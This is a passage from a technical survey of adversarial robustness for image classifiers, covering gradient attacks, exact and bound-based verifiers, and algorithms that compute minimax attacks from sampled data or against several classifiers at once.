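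PGD can also fail when the loss is almost flat. If a classifier gives the true label a margin of 200, the slope of the logistic loss is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to 0, so PGD doesn't move at all. A defender can create such margins by multiplying every score by 100, which changes neither the predictions nor the adversarial risk. Rounding the pixel values before the network sees them has a similar effect, because the output then changes only in jumps and its slope is 0 almost everywhere. The network in Marro and Lombardi's proof is flat in the same way. A defence that only hides the gradient can look robust until attackers adapt to it. Marro and Lombardi list many defences that attackers broke, beginning with defensive distillation in 2016.

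With more than two classes, the network may still classify an input correctly even at the true maximum of the loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the network gives the true class. Suppose the attacker can reach two points, A and B, where a network with three classes gives the following probabilities.

| | True class | Second class | Third class | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
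| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Correct |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Wrong |

Maximising cross-entropy selects A, although only B fools the network. The attacker can avoid this by instead maximising the highest wrong-label score minus the true-label score, which is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. Targeting each wrong label in turn also avoids it.

AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench uses, combines four attacks with different weaknesses. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a ratio of score differences that stays the same when a defender multiplies all scores by a constant. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth uses no gradients and changes random square patches of the image, keeping a change if it brings the network closer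 to an error. The network counts as fooled on an input if any of the attacks succeeds, so the combined error rate is at least as high as that of each attack. This rate is still a lower bound on the network's error under the best possible attack, because an adversarial example may exist for an input even when all four attacks fail.

### How close attacks come to the optimum

For small networks, researchers can compute the smallest successful perturbation exactly and compare it with the perturbations that attacks find. Marro and Lombardi did this for about 2,250 test images from each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used three architectures per dataset, with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and trained each one in three ways, two of them adversarial. They ran PGD, five other attacks and random noise on every image and kept the smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbation. They then used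 MIPVerify, an exact solver, to search for the true minimum.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess over the true minimum, slower attack settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Average excess over the true minimum, faster attack settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| Share of images with an excess below 1/255, slower settings | 79.8% | 98.4% |
| Share of images left out because the solver did not finish | 11.95% | 16.30% |

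The attacks found distances close to the true ones, and spending more time on them made little difference. The faster settings took about 8 hours on one desktop computer, while the slower settings and the exact solver together took about 45,000 hours of processor time on a cluster. The amount by which the attack distances exceeded the true ones was also predictable, since a straight line fitted to the attack distances explained on average more than 99% of the variation in the true distances. Dropping random noise and the one-step attack from the set changed almost nothing, and Marro and Lombardi conclude that the choice of attacks matters more than their number.

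These results may overstate how well the attacks work, because the attacks might do worst on the images where the solver failed. The networks were also weak by current standards. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48% to 56% of unperturbed images correctly.

The excess here is 2% to 5%, yet PGD failed on 244 images in the other experiment. The results differ partly because a set of attacks is stronger than PGD alone. The fixed budget may also contribute. If an attack overestimates every distance by 4%, then at a budget of 0.3 it misses exactly those images whose smallest successful perturbation is between about 0.288 and 0.3. An ordinary network may have few such images. Adversarial training at a budget of 0.3 is meant to push the smallest perturbation for every image just beyond 0.3, so many images could end up close to the limit, where a small overestimate can make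 the attack fail.

### Exact verifiers

A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged (active) or outputs 0 (inactive). Once we fix the state of every ReLU, the network is a linear function, and standard methods quickly find the worst perturbation consistent with those states. But *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. With 300 ReLUs there could be about 10⁹⁰ combinations, so checking each one in turn is infeasible even for small networks.

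The Reluplex algorithm avoids most of this work. It first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLUs, and the bounds it derives often show that a ReLU can only be active or only inactive. It splits the problem into two cases only where it has to. Katz and colleagues used it on a family of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, built for a system that prevents aircraft collisions. The running time depends heavily on the budget, because a larger budget leaves more ReLUs that could be in either state. For one input, proving that no adversarial example existed took 6 seconds at the smallest budget tested and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at the largest.

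Faster methods settle for bounds. Suppose that, within the budget, the input y of a ReLU can range from l < 0 to u > 0. Weng and colleagues replace the ReLU with two parallel lines,

u/(u−l) · y ≤ max(0, y) ≤ u/(u−l) · (y − l).

When a ReLU's input y ranges from l = −1 to u = 3, its output lies between 0.75y and 0.75(y + 1). Applying such lines layer by layer gives a lower bound on the true label's score relative to the other labels' scores, over all permitted perturbations. If this bound is positive, no attack within the budget can succeed. On small networks, this method certified perturbation sizes two to three times smaller than the exact minimum, but it ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. It handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on a single processor core.

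Current verifiers combine both ideas. They first compute bounds of this kind. If the result is inconclusive, they split the problem into cases, such as a chosen ReLU being active or inactive, and compute tighter bounds for each. This procedure, called branch and bound, gives an exact answer if it runs to completion. α,β-CROWN, a verifier of this type that runs on graphics processors, placed first among 13 tools in the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Its developers add an exact integer-programming method only for smaller networks.

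The competition's tasks now go far beyond 300 ReLUs. They include benchmarks named after VGG-16, which has about 138 million parameters in its standard form, and after vision transformers. The tools can't necessarily settle every question about a network on the list. The time limits for all tasks in a benchmark can total at most six hours, which allows an average of 3.6 minutes per image for 100 images, and a tool that runs out of time on a task scores nothing for it. Ladner and colleagues still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

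The number of parameters therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a verifier will succeed. A verifier may easily handle a large network at an image where the budget is tiny and most ReLUs cannot change state, yet fail on a much smaller network at a larger budget. Finding the smallest successful perturbation is also harder than deciding whether any exists within a fixed budget, and MIPVerify sometimes failed to find it even on Marro and Lombardi's small networks.

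Even a proof depends on how a computer runs the network. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round the network's results, so different software can give different labels to a point extremely close to the decision boundary. Since 2026 the competition's organisers have checked each claimed adversarial example in one fixed software environment and no longer allow its input to exceed the budget, even by a small tolerance.

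### Worst-case hardness and typical networks

NP-hardness doesn't show which networks are hard to attack or how common they are. The networks in the proofs compute logical formulas and have almost no gradient for an attacker to follow, and training on photographs would not produce them. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose these networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise. A theorem about typical networks would need assumptions about the data and the training method, and they expect such proofs to be very difficult except in special cases.

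They nevertheless conjecture that the difference in difficulty between attack and defence matters in practice. Trained networks can represent very complicated functions, and the corresponding logic problems one level above NP are much harder for existing software than 3-SAT is. The comparison also suggests that attacks may usually be manageable, since modern programs solve many large 3-SAT problems even though 3-SAT is hard in the worst case. Their measurements support this, at least for small networks.

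The difficulty also depends on the goal. Finding one adversarial example is easy when an input has many, as seems true for most ordinary networks. Proving that an input has none, or finding one of the few that remain for a robust network, is much harder. The hardness results therefore matter most to a defender who wants to know a robust network's true adversarial risk, and less to an attacker facing an ordinary network.

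They also do little to explain why attacks fail to transfer. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, PGD fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on nearly every image, but its perturbations rarely fooled other ordinary networks. A perfect solver could have raised the error on the ResNet-50 by at most one percentage point, and its objective would not have favoured perturbations that also fool other networks.

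## Computing the minimax attack from a sample of data

With two classes and a finite set of labelled inputs, an attacker can compute a minimax attack exactly in polynomial time. This attack on every classifier is easier to compute than the best attack on a single network, which is NP-hard to find, because it depends only on the inputs, their labels and the budget. The attacker doesn't have to search through the workings of a network.

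### Two classes

Suppose there are N equally likely inputs. The attacker computes the attack in three steps.

1. Draw a line between two inputs if they have different labels and are at most 2ε apart. The attacker can then move both to their midpoint.
2. Choose as many lines as possible without using any input twice. This choice is a maximum matching.
3. Move each matched pair to its midpoint and leave all other inputs where they are.

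Every classifier mislabels one input of each matched pair, so m pairs guarantee an error of at least m/N.

For example, suppose ε = 1, the − inputs are at 0, 1 and 4, and the + inputs are at 1.8, 2.5 and 7. The table gives the distances between them.

| | + at 1.8 | + at 2.5 | + at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| − at 0 | 1.8 (line) | 2.5 | 7 |
| − at 1 | 0.8 (line) | 1.5 (line) | 6 |
| − at 4 | 2.2 | 1.5 (line) | 3 |

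The input at 7 has no possible partner, so there can be at most two pairs. One maximum matching pairs 0 with 1.8 and 1 with 2.5. The attacker moves the first pair to 0.9 and the second to 1.75, which guarantees an error of at least 2/6. A classifier that predicts − up to 5.5 and + above it keeps the error to 2/6. It mislabels the inputs at 1.8 and 2.5 but no others, because the attacker can move 4 only as far as 5, and 7 only as far as 6. Hence V = 2/6.

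To find a maximum matching, an algorithm starts with any matching and improves it. Suppose the − input at 4 were missing and the algorithm had paired 1 with 1.8. The inputs at 0 and 2.5 would then have no free partner. But the path from 0 to 1.8 to 1 to 2.5 alternates between unused and used lines, and swapping them gives two pairs instead of one. If no such path exists, the matching is as large as possible. Each search for a path takes polynomial time, and at most N/2 searches can succeed.

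If the inputs have different probabilities, the attacker may have to split one input's probability among several partners, as in the earlier example with a − input at 0 and + inputs on both sides. Finding the best split is a maximum-flow problem, which standard algorithms also solve in polynomial time.

The best matching and the best classifier always give the same error because of the König–Egerváry theorem. A cover is a set of inputs that contains at least one end of every line. No cover can be smaller than a matching, because the lines of a matching share no inputs and a cover must contain at least one input from each. By the theorem, the largest matching and the smallest cover have the same size when lines run only between two classes.

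Covers correspond to classifiers. The inputs on which an attacker can make a classifier fail always form a cover, since no classifier can withstand attack at both ends of a line. Conversely, given any cover, no two inputs outside it with different labels can meet, so some classifier labels everything within reach of those inputs correctly and fails only on the cover. In the example, the smallest cover consists of the inputs at 1.8 and 2.5. The theorem is therefore the finite form of strong duality for two classes, and Bhagoji and colleagues note that their result for general distributions is essentially equivalent to the theorem on finite spaces.

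### More than two classes

With K classes, up to K inputs with different labels may be able to meet at one point. Let a group be any such set of inputs, including each single input as a group of one. For each group G, the attacker chooses a weight w(G) ≥ 0, the amount of probability that each member sends to the meeting point. A classifier can get at most w(G) right there, because only one label is correct at a time. The attacker therefore solves

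minimise Σ w(G), subject to Σ{G contains i} w(G) = pᵢ for every input i,

where pᵢ is the probability of input i. The minimum equals 1 − V, where V covers randomised classifiers. This is a linear program, since the objective and all the constraints are linear in the weights. In the example with six inputs, the best solution uses two pairs and two single inputs, each with weight 1/6, so V = 1 − 4/6. In the earlier triangle example, where any two of three inputs can meet but not all three, it gives each pair a weight of 1/6, and V = 1 − 1/2.

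In the program's dual, each input i has a value qᵢ, and the values in any group add up to at most 1. These are the q values in Dai and colleagues' calculation, where qᵢ is the probability that the best classifier labels input i correctly. With more than two classes, they may be fractions, such as 1/2 for each corner of the triangle, so the König–Egerváry theorem no longer applies.

The same problem exists for general distributions. Optimal transport is the problem of finding the most efficient plan for turning one distribution into another, and multimarginal optimal transport links several distributions at once. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, proved that the multiclass game is equivalent to a multimarginal problem with one distribution per class. In their geometric description, the attacker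 moves each class and then looks for the smallest distribution λ that is at least as large as every moved class at every point. The total probability of λ is the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach on the attacked data, so the attacker tries to make the classes overlap as much as possible. For a finite dataset, the attacker needs to consider only meeting points of K or fewer inputs.

The attack is hard to compute because there can be so many groups. If the budget is large enough for all inputs to meet, every nonempty set with at most one input from each class is a group. For 10 classes with 100 inputs each, that makes 101¹⁰ − 1 groups, or about 10²⁰. This number grows exponentially with the number of classes, and multimarginal transport problems are NP-hard in general.

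When the budget is small, most sets of inputs cannot meet. An algorithm can list the sets that can by starting from single inputs and building upwards, because a set can meet only if all its smaller subsets can. The difficulty of checking a set depends on the norm. With an ℓ∞ budget, each input can move anywhere within a box, and boxes share a point whenever every two of them overlap, so checking pairs is enough. With an ℓ2 budget, the algorithm must find the smallest ball that contains all the inputs and check that its radius is at most ε.

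### Limiting the size of groups

*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) shortens the list further by allowing groups of at most L inputs. All classes remain in the problem, but inputs from no more than L of them can be moved to the same point. For 10 classes of 100 inputs, there are at most about 120 million groups with L = 3 and 451,000 with L = 2. The restriction limits the attacker's options, so the result is still a lower bound on V.

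García Trillos and colleagues also limit how much the bound can lose. If the best unrestricted attack gives groups of size k a total weight of W_k, the loss is at most

Σ{k > L} (k/L − 1) · W_k.

The proof divides the weight of each large group equally among its subsets of size L. For example, if three equally likely inputs can all meet, the unrestricted attack uses one group of weight 1/3, so V = 2/3. With L = 2, the attacker has to use three pairs of weight 1/6, and the bound falls to 1/2. The loss of 1/6 equals the maximum the formula allows, (3/2 − 1) · 1/3.

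Their first method solves the restricted linear program exactly. The second, Sinkhorn's algorithm, adds a term to the objective that favours spreading weight over many groups. The strength of this term is η. The solution then has the form

w(G) = exp[(Σ{i in G} gᵢ − 1)/η],

with only one unknown number gᵢ for each input. The algorithm starts with every gᵢ at 0. In each round it picks the class whose inputs' total weights are furthest from their required probabilities, and adjusts the numbers for that class until the totals match. It stops when the remaining mismatch over all classes is small enough. A final rounding step scales down any excess and assigns what is missing to single inputs, which turns the weights into a valid attack.

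The extra term lowers the bound. If two equally likely inputs can be perturbed to the same point, V is 1/2, but solving the equations for w(G) gives a bound of 0.495 when η = 0.1 and 0.299 when η = 0.5. A large η leaves too much weight on single inputs that the attacker should pair. García Trillos and colleagues typically use values near 0.01, because smaller values cause numerical problems.

They tested both methods on 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets and groups of up to two or three images.

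| | Linear program | Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|
| Result for a given L | Exact | Always somewhat lower |
| Growth of worst-case running time, no limit on group size | 100³⁰ | 100¹⁰ |
| Growth of worst-case running time, L = 3 | 100⁹ | 100³ |
| Large budgets | Stopped after a time limit | Still feasible |

The bounds for L = 2 and L = 3 were almost identical when both were below 0.3. To compare them with the true optimum, García Trillos and colleagues also solved smaller problems with four classes of 50 images and no limit on group size. In almost all of these, pairs alone gave the exact value of V up to about 0.3. Above that, the restricted bounds were sometimes lower than V, especially for ℓ∞ budgets. The researchers consider this range less relevant, since a V of 0.2 already suggests training with a smaller budget.

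At the usual ℓ∞ budgets on these datasets, where the measured V is 0, there are probably no pairs and the calculation is trivial. It takes a lot of computation only at budgets that let many images meet, where a small increase in the budget can sharply increase the number of groups.

A larger budget can also change the best attack completely. García Trillos and colleagues give an example with six equally likely inputs from three classes. Three of the inputs form a triangle with sides of 1, and each has an outer partner of another class about 2.02 away. When the budget is between 0.58 and 1.01, the best attack moves the three inner inputs to a single point and guarantees an error of 2/6. When the budget is slightly larger, the best attack moves each inner input and its outer partner to a shared point, which guarantees an error of 3/6. The inner inputs now move outwards rather than inwards,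 so an attacker cannot get the second attack by enlarging the first.

### Genetic column generation

Limiting the size of groups works less well when many classes overlap. Testing fewer images per class would also reduce the number of groups, but V computed from a sample is too low on average, and more so for smaller samples. *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* (Penka, 2024) avoids both restrictions by using the fact that a linear program with N constraints has an optimal solution with at most N positive variables. A thousand inputs therefore need at most a thousand groups, even if there are 10²⁰ to choose from.

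The algorithm looks for these groups in the following way.

1. Start with only the single inputs and solve the linear program.
2. Pick a group that the current solution uses. Add an input from another class to it, or exchange one of its members for another input.
3. Keep the new group if its members can meet within the budget. After trying a fixed number of groups, solve the program again with the longer list.
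4. Repeat until no new groups turn up or time runs out.

Every intermediate solution is a valid attack, so the algorithm gives a lower bound on V whenever it stops. But it may get stuck below the optimum. Proving that a solution is optimal requires showing that no missing group violates the dual constraints, and there may be too many missing groups to check.

Penka first tried the method on 1,000 points in the plane, drawn from ten overlapping normal distributions. At the largest budget, there were nearly 10 million groups to list. The genetic search ran for at most five minutes and came within 1% of the optimum at every budget. The second test used 3,000 images from 30 classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. At an ℓ2 budget of 5.4, some groups contained 11 images, and listing all the groups took about 45 minutes. The genetic search again came within 1% wherever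 Penka could calculate the exact optimum. At larger budgets, the search had not converged when he stopped it, so the bounds there may be too low.

Penka also studied an attacker who has no fixed budget but incurs a penalty for each move proportional to its squared distance. Any group of inputs with different labels can then be moved to the same point. The algorithm for this version can use the dual values to reject unhelpful groups immediately, since adding a group improves the solution only if its members' dual values add up to more than its penalty. It also deletes unused groups to keep the list short. On the CIFAR-100 images, it converged in less than 400 seconds when moves were heavily penalized, but not when they were lightly penalized.

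### Updating the classifier and the attack together

In particle methods, which do not list groups, the attacker keeps several movable copies of each input, called particles, and gives each one a weight. The defender keeps one or more networks and gives each of these a weight too. In each round, every particle takes a PGD step on the networks' average loss, and every network takes a step that lowers its loss on the weighted particles. Each side also shifts weight towards its more successful particles or networks. With one particle per input and one network, this closely resembles adversarial training, except that the perturbed inputs carry over from one round to the next.

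The attacker's and defender's weights may keep changing without converging. In Example 2, where c₁ fails near 0.95 and c₂ near −0.95, suppose the defender mostly uses c₁. The attacker shifts weight to the particle at 0.95, the defender then uses c₂ more, and the attacker moves weight to −0.95. The weights keep circling the equilibrium, where each side divides its weight equally, but their averages over time approach it. For a fixed list of particles and classifiers, a standard result in game theory shows that, with a suitable update rule, the averages come within about 1/√T of the equilibrium value after T rounds.

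That guarantee no longer applies once the particles move and the networks learn. A particle can stop at a local maximum, as PGD can. In Example 2, a particle that starts at 0 has zero gradient because neither classifier's prediction changes near 0.

A less obvious weakness is that particles from different classes rarely land on exactly the same point. Suppose a − particle ends at 0.749 and a + particle at 0.751. A classifier that can use any decision region can put a boundary between them and label both correctly, so the attack does not guarantee any error. The matching algorithm avoids this problem by sending both inputs to exactly 0.75. The particles may still fool networks whose predictions cannot change over such a short distance, but those networks are a restricted family of classifiers. Particle methods are therefore better suited to games against networks than to computing V.

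### From sampled inputs to new ones

Frank and Niles-Weed list computing optimal attacks as an open problem. Matching and linear programming solve it for a finite sample, but an attacker usually wants to perturb inputs outside the sample, and the solution doesn't specify where to move them.

One simple idea is to give each new input the same shift as the nearest sampled input with the same label. In the example with six inputs, a new − input at 0.5 could get the same shift as the input at 0, which moves it right by 0.9 to 1.4. A new + input at 1.9 could get the same shift as the input at 1.8, which moves it left by 0.9 to 1.0. Both shifts are within the budget, but the two inputs don't land on the same point, so some classifier can label both correctly. The attack therefore loses its guarantee, as it did for the particles. The attack on two Gaussian classes avoids this problem because the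 attacker knows the distributions, and one fixed shift for each class makes the classes overlap as much as the budget allows.

The attacker also needs the true label of each new input, because the attack moves inputs from the two classes in different directions. This is a minor obstacle with photographs, because the attacker can usually see what they show.

A slightly different sample can require a different attack. If the + input at 1.8 were at 2.1 instead, it would be too far from the input at 0 to meet it, but close enough to meet the one at 4. V would still be 2/6, but every maximum matching would have to use 1 and 4. The attack that paired 0 with 1.8 and 1 with 2.5 left the input at 4 in place, but in the new sample the attacker has to move it. Even the original sample has several maximum matchings, including one that leaves 0 in place and moves 1 and 4. An attacker who learns from one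 solution where inputs should go may therefore be learning an arbitrary choice made by the algorithm.

The defender's side of the solution extends to new inputs more easily. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* gives a formula that turns the dual values into a classifier defined at every point x. With a fixed budget, the probability of predicting class i at x is the largest value q among the sampled inputs of class i within distance ε of x, or 0 if there are none. These probabilities add up to at most 1, because the attacker could move all the inputs involved to x. The classifier can divide any remaining probability among the classes arbitrarily. A similar formula works for cross-entropy.

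This classifier is optimal for the sample but may be of little use on new photographs. At 8/255, a new image is unlikely to be within reach of any training image. When it is not, the formula gives every class a probability of 0 and does not determine a prediction.

### What the central limit theorems settle

An unstable matching would matter less if the attacker could show that the solution for a sample approaches the solution for the whole distribution as the sample grows. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, dated September 2026, proves this for a modified game that replaces the attacker's fixed budget with a penalty. The penalty is a continuous and strictly convex function of the move, such as (distance/ε)^p with p > 1. As p grows, this penalty acts more like a fixed budget of ε, because it becomes almost zero for moves shorter than ε and extremely large for longer ones. Penka's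 squared-distance penalty is the case p = 2.

Let V̂ₙ be the value of this game for a random sample of n inputs. The first theorem states that

√n · (V̂ₙ − average of V̂ₙ) approaches N(0, σ²).

Here σ² is the variance of g(x, y), the counterpart of the dual value q for an input x with label y. The theorem assumes that the optimal g is unique. Since g lies between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, so for large n the standard deviation of V̂ₙ is roughly 1/(2√n) or less. For 10,000 inputs, that is about 0.005 or less.

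This result describes how much V̂ₙ varies from sample to sample, but not how far its average is from the true value, which can be a much larger amount. In the earlier fixed-budget example with 3,072 normally distributed coordinates, the sample V is practically always 0 although the true V is 1/2, so different samples give the same wrong value. The theorem doesn't cover fixed budgets, but because it compares V̂ₙ with its own average, it doesn't rule out a similar error in the cases it does cover.

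A second theorem does compare the sample with the true distribution, but only after adding the same random noise to both. The difference between the two noisy values again shrinks like 1/√n. But noise can change the value of the game, as it did when Pydi and Jog replaced images with noisy clouds, so the theorem gives the sampling error for the noisy problem and leaves the value without noise unknown.

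The paper's stability results, which concern the attack more directly, show that when a sequence of samples converges to the true distribution, some subsequence of their optimal attacks converges to an optimal attack for that distribution. If each class also has a density and its inputs occupy a connected region, the optimal attack is unique, for any number of classes. Together, these results imply that the whole sequence of attacks converges to it, whichever optimal attack is chosen for each sample. For two classes, g is also unique under the same conditions, unless the optimal attack merges all the probability of both classes.

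The paper shows that a classifier that is optimal for the sample has an excess risk on the true distribution of at most a constant times n^(−1/d), where d ≥ 3 is the number of coordinates. Halving this bound takes 2^d times as many inputs, which is infeasible for images with d = 3,072. If the data lie near a surface of much lower dimension, that dimension replaces d, but even with 30 dimensions, halving the bound takes about a billion times as much data. The excess risk may fall faster than this upper bound. The paper gives no comparable rate for the attack.

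None of these theorems applies to the fixed budget used in most transfer experiments. With a fixed budget, a tiny change in the data can make V jump, as in the earlier example with three classes that can barely meet. The paper proves that when a sequence of samples converges to the true distribution, the limit of their values can be lower than the true V but never higher. A large sample therefore does not guarantee an attack close to the one for the whole distribution, and computing that attack remains an open problem.

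## Attacking many classifiers at once

An attacker who expects to face one of several known classifiers needs an attack that works on all of them, but it need not work on any others. This is the minimax attack for a restricted family of classifiers, and it exists by Meunier and colleagues' theorem. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) studies how to compute it. In the paper's game, the defender picks one of n classifiers and the attacker picks a perturbation v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ ε. Both may choose at random. The attacker knows all n classifiers but not which one the defender will draw.

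A small example shows why the attacker has to randomise. Suppose the input is the origin of the plane, its label is + and the budget is 1. Let θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ be unit vectors 120° apart, and let classifier k predict + when its score θₖ·x + 0.4 is positive. The perturbation v = θ₃ lowers the first two scores to −0.1 and raises the third to 1.4, so it fools classifiers 1 and 2. No perturbation fools all three, because the three scores always add up to 1.2. The defender can therefore defeat any fixed perturbation by using a classifier that it doesn't fool. An attacker who picks θ₁, θ₂ or θ₃ with equal probability fools each classifier two thirds of the time. No attack does better against a defender who picks one of the three classifiers with equal probability.

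A common shortcut is to average the classifiers' scores and attack the average. In this example the average score is 0.4 everywhere, so no perturbation changes it and the shortcut fails. Even when a perturbation makes the average wrong, this may be because one classifier's score is very wrong while the others still classify the input correctly.

Perdomo and Singer solve the game separately for each input, which gives a valid attack on the whole dataset but not always the best one. They claim that this loses no generality, but the attack can be much weaker than the best one if the defender has to use the same mixture for all inputs. In Example 1, f is vulnerable only at the + input and g only at the − input. A defender who could choose between f and g separately for each input would never err, so the game has value 0 at each input and leaving both inputs alone counts as optimal. But if the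 defender must use the same mixture for both inputs, moving both guarantees an error of 1/2.

### Searching the decision regions

With k possible labels, n classifiers divide the input space into at most kⁿ regions, one for each combination of predictions. A mixture's probability of error is constant within each region. To find a best response, the attacker looks for the region within reach where this probability is highest.

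For linear classifiers, each region is convex because linear inequalities define it. The attacker can find the shortest perturbation into a region in polynomial time by minimising a quadratic function subject to n(k−1) linear inequalities. After doing this for every region, the attacker discards the perturbations longer than ε and keeps the most damaging of the rest. If the number of classifiers is fixed, the total time is polynomial in the number of input coordinates. Five classifiers with three labels require at most 243 such calculations, but 30 classifiers with two labels allow about a billion combinations of labels.

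Perdomo and Singer state that finding a best response is NP-hard when the number of classifiers can grow. Their proof addresses a different question, whether some perturbation gives the mixture an error of exactly B. It uses subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total. The input is the origin with label −, and classifier i predicts + when coordinate i is positive. If the defender uses the classifiers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an attacker can produce an error of exactly 0.7 by raising the first and third coordinates. But an attacker who wants the largest error can raise every coordinate and get an error of 1.

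A short argument by Meunier and colleagues does show that maximising the error is hard. Suppose the defender picks one of L linear classifiers with equal probability, and classifier k predicts + when θₖ·x ≥ 0. The input is again the origin, now with label +. A perturbation τ fools classifier k when θₖ·τ < 0. (Their formula also counts θₖ·τ = 0 as an error, which would make leaving the input unchanged optimal, so the inequality has to be strict.)

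We can treat each vector −θₖ as a data point with label +, and τ as the weights of a linear classifier. This classifier labels −θₖ correctly if and only if τ fools classifier k. The best attack is therefore the linear classifier with the fewest errors on the L data points, and finding it is a known NP-hard problem. The size of the budget doesn't matter, because shortening τ doesn't change the sign of any score.

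Each of these classifiers is trivial to attack alone, unlike the networks in the earlier hardness proofs. The hard part is finding the largest group of classifiers that one perturbation can fool. The difficulty also depends on the number of coordinates. With two coordinates, 30 straight boundaries divide the plane into at most 466 regions, which an attacker could easily search.

### From best responses to an equilibrium attack

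An attacker who can compute best responses can combine them into a minimax attack with the multiplicative weights method. It works as follows.

1. Give all n classifiers equal weight.
2. Find a best response to the mixture with these weights.
3. Multiply the weight of every classifier that this perturbation fools by 1 − β, where β is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.
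4. After T rounds, attack by choosing one of the T perturbations at random.

The attack shifts weight toward classifiers it has not yet fooled, so later perturbations concentrate on them. Here is the three-classifier example with β = 1/2.

| Round | Weights of classifiers 1, 2 and 3 | Best response | Classifiers fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | θ₃ | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | θ₂ | 1 and 3 |
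| 3 | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | θ₁ | 2 and 3 |

The weights are then equal again, and the three perturbations together form the minimax attack.

With n classifiers, about 4 ln n/δ² rounds bring the attack within δ of the value of the game. For five classifiers and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,600 rounds. Perdomo and Singer ran only 30, after which the proof guarantees an attack within 0.46 of the optimum. They report that the method converges much faster in practice.

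The guarantee requires exact best responses. For neural networks, whose decision regions are not convex, Perdomo and Singer approximate the best response by running PGD on a weighted sum of losses. Each loss is zero once its classifier is wrong, so only the classifiers not yet fooled contribute to the gradient. For linear classifiers, they prove that if one permitted perturbation fools the whole set, PGD brings the weighted sum as close to zero as desired. They describe this as finding the best response, but a perturbation that stops just short of every decision boundary also has a sum close to zero and does not fool any of the classifiers.

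Running more rounds does not necessarily correct such errors. Meunier and colleagues analyse a similar method for computing the defender's best mixture. If an approximate best response gets each classifier's loss wrong by up to δ, their bound on the mixture's excess risk includes a 2δ term that does not shrink with more rounds.

Perdomo and Singer tested the attacks on five linear classifiers for the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2, and on five ImageNet networks with different architectures. The ℓ2 budgets were 1.3 and 0.8. Each test used 100 images that all five classifiers had labelled correctly. For each image, the researchers took the accuracy of the classifier that the attack fooled least often, and the table gives the averages.

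| Attack | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the attacks on single classifiers | 100% | 99% |
| Attack on the averaged classifier | 55% | 55% |
| One best response to the equal mixture (PGD for the networks) | 30% | 36% |
| Multiplicative weights with PGD | 52% | 24.2% |
| Multiplicative weights with exact best responses | 16.8% | Not computed |

The linear classifiers were deliberately made to differ by having each ignore a random 75% of the pixels. This helps explain why attacking a single classifier, even with a budget of 40, left at least one classifier with an accuracy of 99% or more.

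A fixed perturbation fooled all five linear classifiers on 70% of the images. At least one classifier remained correct on the other 30%, which is the figure in the table. On those images, randomising reduced the highest accuracy from 100% to an average of 56%.

With PGD, the most accurate of the five linear classifiers had an accuracy of 52%, so PGD must have missed some perturbations that would have fooled all five. It also missed some best responses on the neural networks. An exact best response to the equal mixture would have given the lowest possible average accuracy over the five networks, but further rounds lowered that average from 16.2% to 15.1%. The optimal attack on these networks could be considerably stronger than the one in the table.

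### Training a generator against a classifier

An attacker may know only what kind of classifier to expect. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, assume that the attacker knows a family F containing the target, such as all networks of one architecture, and has data similar to the target's training data. The attacker cannot query the target. Instead, the attacker trains a generator g, a network that receives an input x, its label y and a random number z, and returns a perturbed input within the budget. At the same time, a classifier f from the family learns to label the perturbed inputs correctly. The generator and the classifier play the game

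max_g min_{f in F} E[ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y)] + λE[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where ℓ is the loss and E is the average over the data and z. The second term keeps f accurate on ordinary inputs, because real targets usually have ordinary training. Bose and colleagues found that the attack worked best when λ was greater than zero.

Their theorem states that the value is the same whichever side moves first, under four conditions:

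- The loss is convex in the classifier's scores, as cross-entropy is.
- The distance that defines the budget is convex.
- The generator can produce any permitted attack, including a random one.
- The family is convex, which means that averaging the scores of two of its members gives another member.

The last condition holds for the family of all classifiers and for linear classifiers with fixed features. It generally fails for networks of a fixed size, since the average of two networks with 100 hidden neurons each may need 200 neurons to represent. Bose and colleagues argue that networks come close to meeting the conditions, but they don't prove the theorem for networks or show that training finds the equilibrium. The theorem also concerns a convex loss such as cross-entropy, so it doesn't guarantee any number of misclassifications.

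When λ = 0, the strength of an attack equals the F-entropy, the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier in the family F can reach on the perturbed data. The F-entropy can only rise as the family shrinks. If F contains every classifier, the attacker has to make the labels uncertain, as in the minimax theory. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this is probably almost impossible because V is close to 0. Any larger guarantee has to come from limits on what the family's classifiers can compute.

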